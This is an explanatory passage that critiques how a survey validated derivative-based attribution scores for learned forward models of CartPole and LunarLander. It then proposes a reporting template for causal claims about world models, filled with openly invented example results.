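da Costa Cunha, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Unifying Causal Reinforcement Learning*, include an example of attribution for forward models in their survey. They trained networks to predict the next state in CartPole, where a cart balances a pole, and LunarLander, where a craft lands on a pad. They scored each state variable by the average size of its derivatives and described the results as causal explanations. They supported this with three checks.

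One test measured stability, or how much the scores varied between nearby states. The variance was 0.003 in CartPole and 0.023 in LunarLander, compared with about 0.075 for random scores. Random numbers between 0 and 1 have a variance of about 0.083, so the baseline was probably little more than a fresh set of random numbers for each state. A method that gave each variable a fixed, arbitrary score would have a variance of zero, the best possible result on this test.

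Another check compared the predicted and actual next states, which had correlations of 0.9997 and 0.994. But each CartPole step covers only a fiftieth of a second, so even a model that copied the current state might do well. Accurate predictions also don't guarantee accurate derivatives.

The third was agreement with physics. In CartPole, the pole's angle scored highest, which the researchers expected because the angle is critical for balancing. The ranking is right, but the score measures how the variables affect the system's motion, not how much they matter for balancing. When the pole is upright and nearly still, the absolute values of the derivatives from the simulator's equations add up to about 1.33 for the angle and between 1.00 and 1.02 for each of the other three variables. Most of each total is the variable's effect on its own next value.

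In LunarLander, horizontal position scored highest, and da Costa Cunha and colleagues explain this by saying that the craft must be in the right place to land. However, a craft in flight moves the same way wherever it is above the ground, so its horizontal position should affect only its own next value, whereas its horizontal velocity affects both the next velocity and the next position. The top score may therefore be a mistake in the model or a result of how the variables were scaled. Comparing the score with a plausible explanation of landing didn't expose the problem.

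Both simulators allow better checks. The researchers could have compared all 16 derivatives in CartPole with those from the equations, or changed one variable at a time and measured the result. The survey itself recommends validating causal models on held-out interventions.

### Reporting the result

A report should state a claim that a measurement could contradict, such as "one unit of push raises the next velocity by 0.1", rather than "the model understands pushing". *MultiEcho* (2026), which measures how trained world models respond to interventions, treats each finding as valid only for the stated model, intervention, starting conditions, time of observation and way of reading the output. The template below follows that approach, with invented results for the cart.

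| Item | Example |
|---|---|
| Claim | One unit of push raises the velocity one step later by 0.1 |
| Data | 10,000 transitions with random pushes between −3 and 3 |
| Score | Derivative of the next velocity with respect to the push, median over 500 states: 0.098 |
| Planted variables | Largest score among 200 unaffected variables: 0.004; weakest planted effect detected: 0.01 |
| Other seeds | 0.094 to 0.103 over ten training runs |
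| Other methods | Integrated gradients, compared with no push: 0.097 per unit |
| Shuffled targets | 0.001 |
| Intervention | Push raised by 1 in 200 new states; measured effect 0.101, standard error 0.002 |
| Where it applies | One step, speeds below 2, no contact with another cart |
| Not tested | Larger pushes, sloping tracks, effects over several steps |

For a map with many cells, the analyst should also report how they chose which cells to test. Testing only the highest-scoring cells can reveal false alarms but not missed effects, so the analyst should also test a random sample of low-scoring cells and report the two error rates separately. If no intervention was possible, the analyst should make a claim about the model, such as "the model predicts a velocity 0.1 higher for each unit of push".
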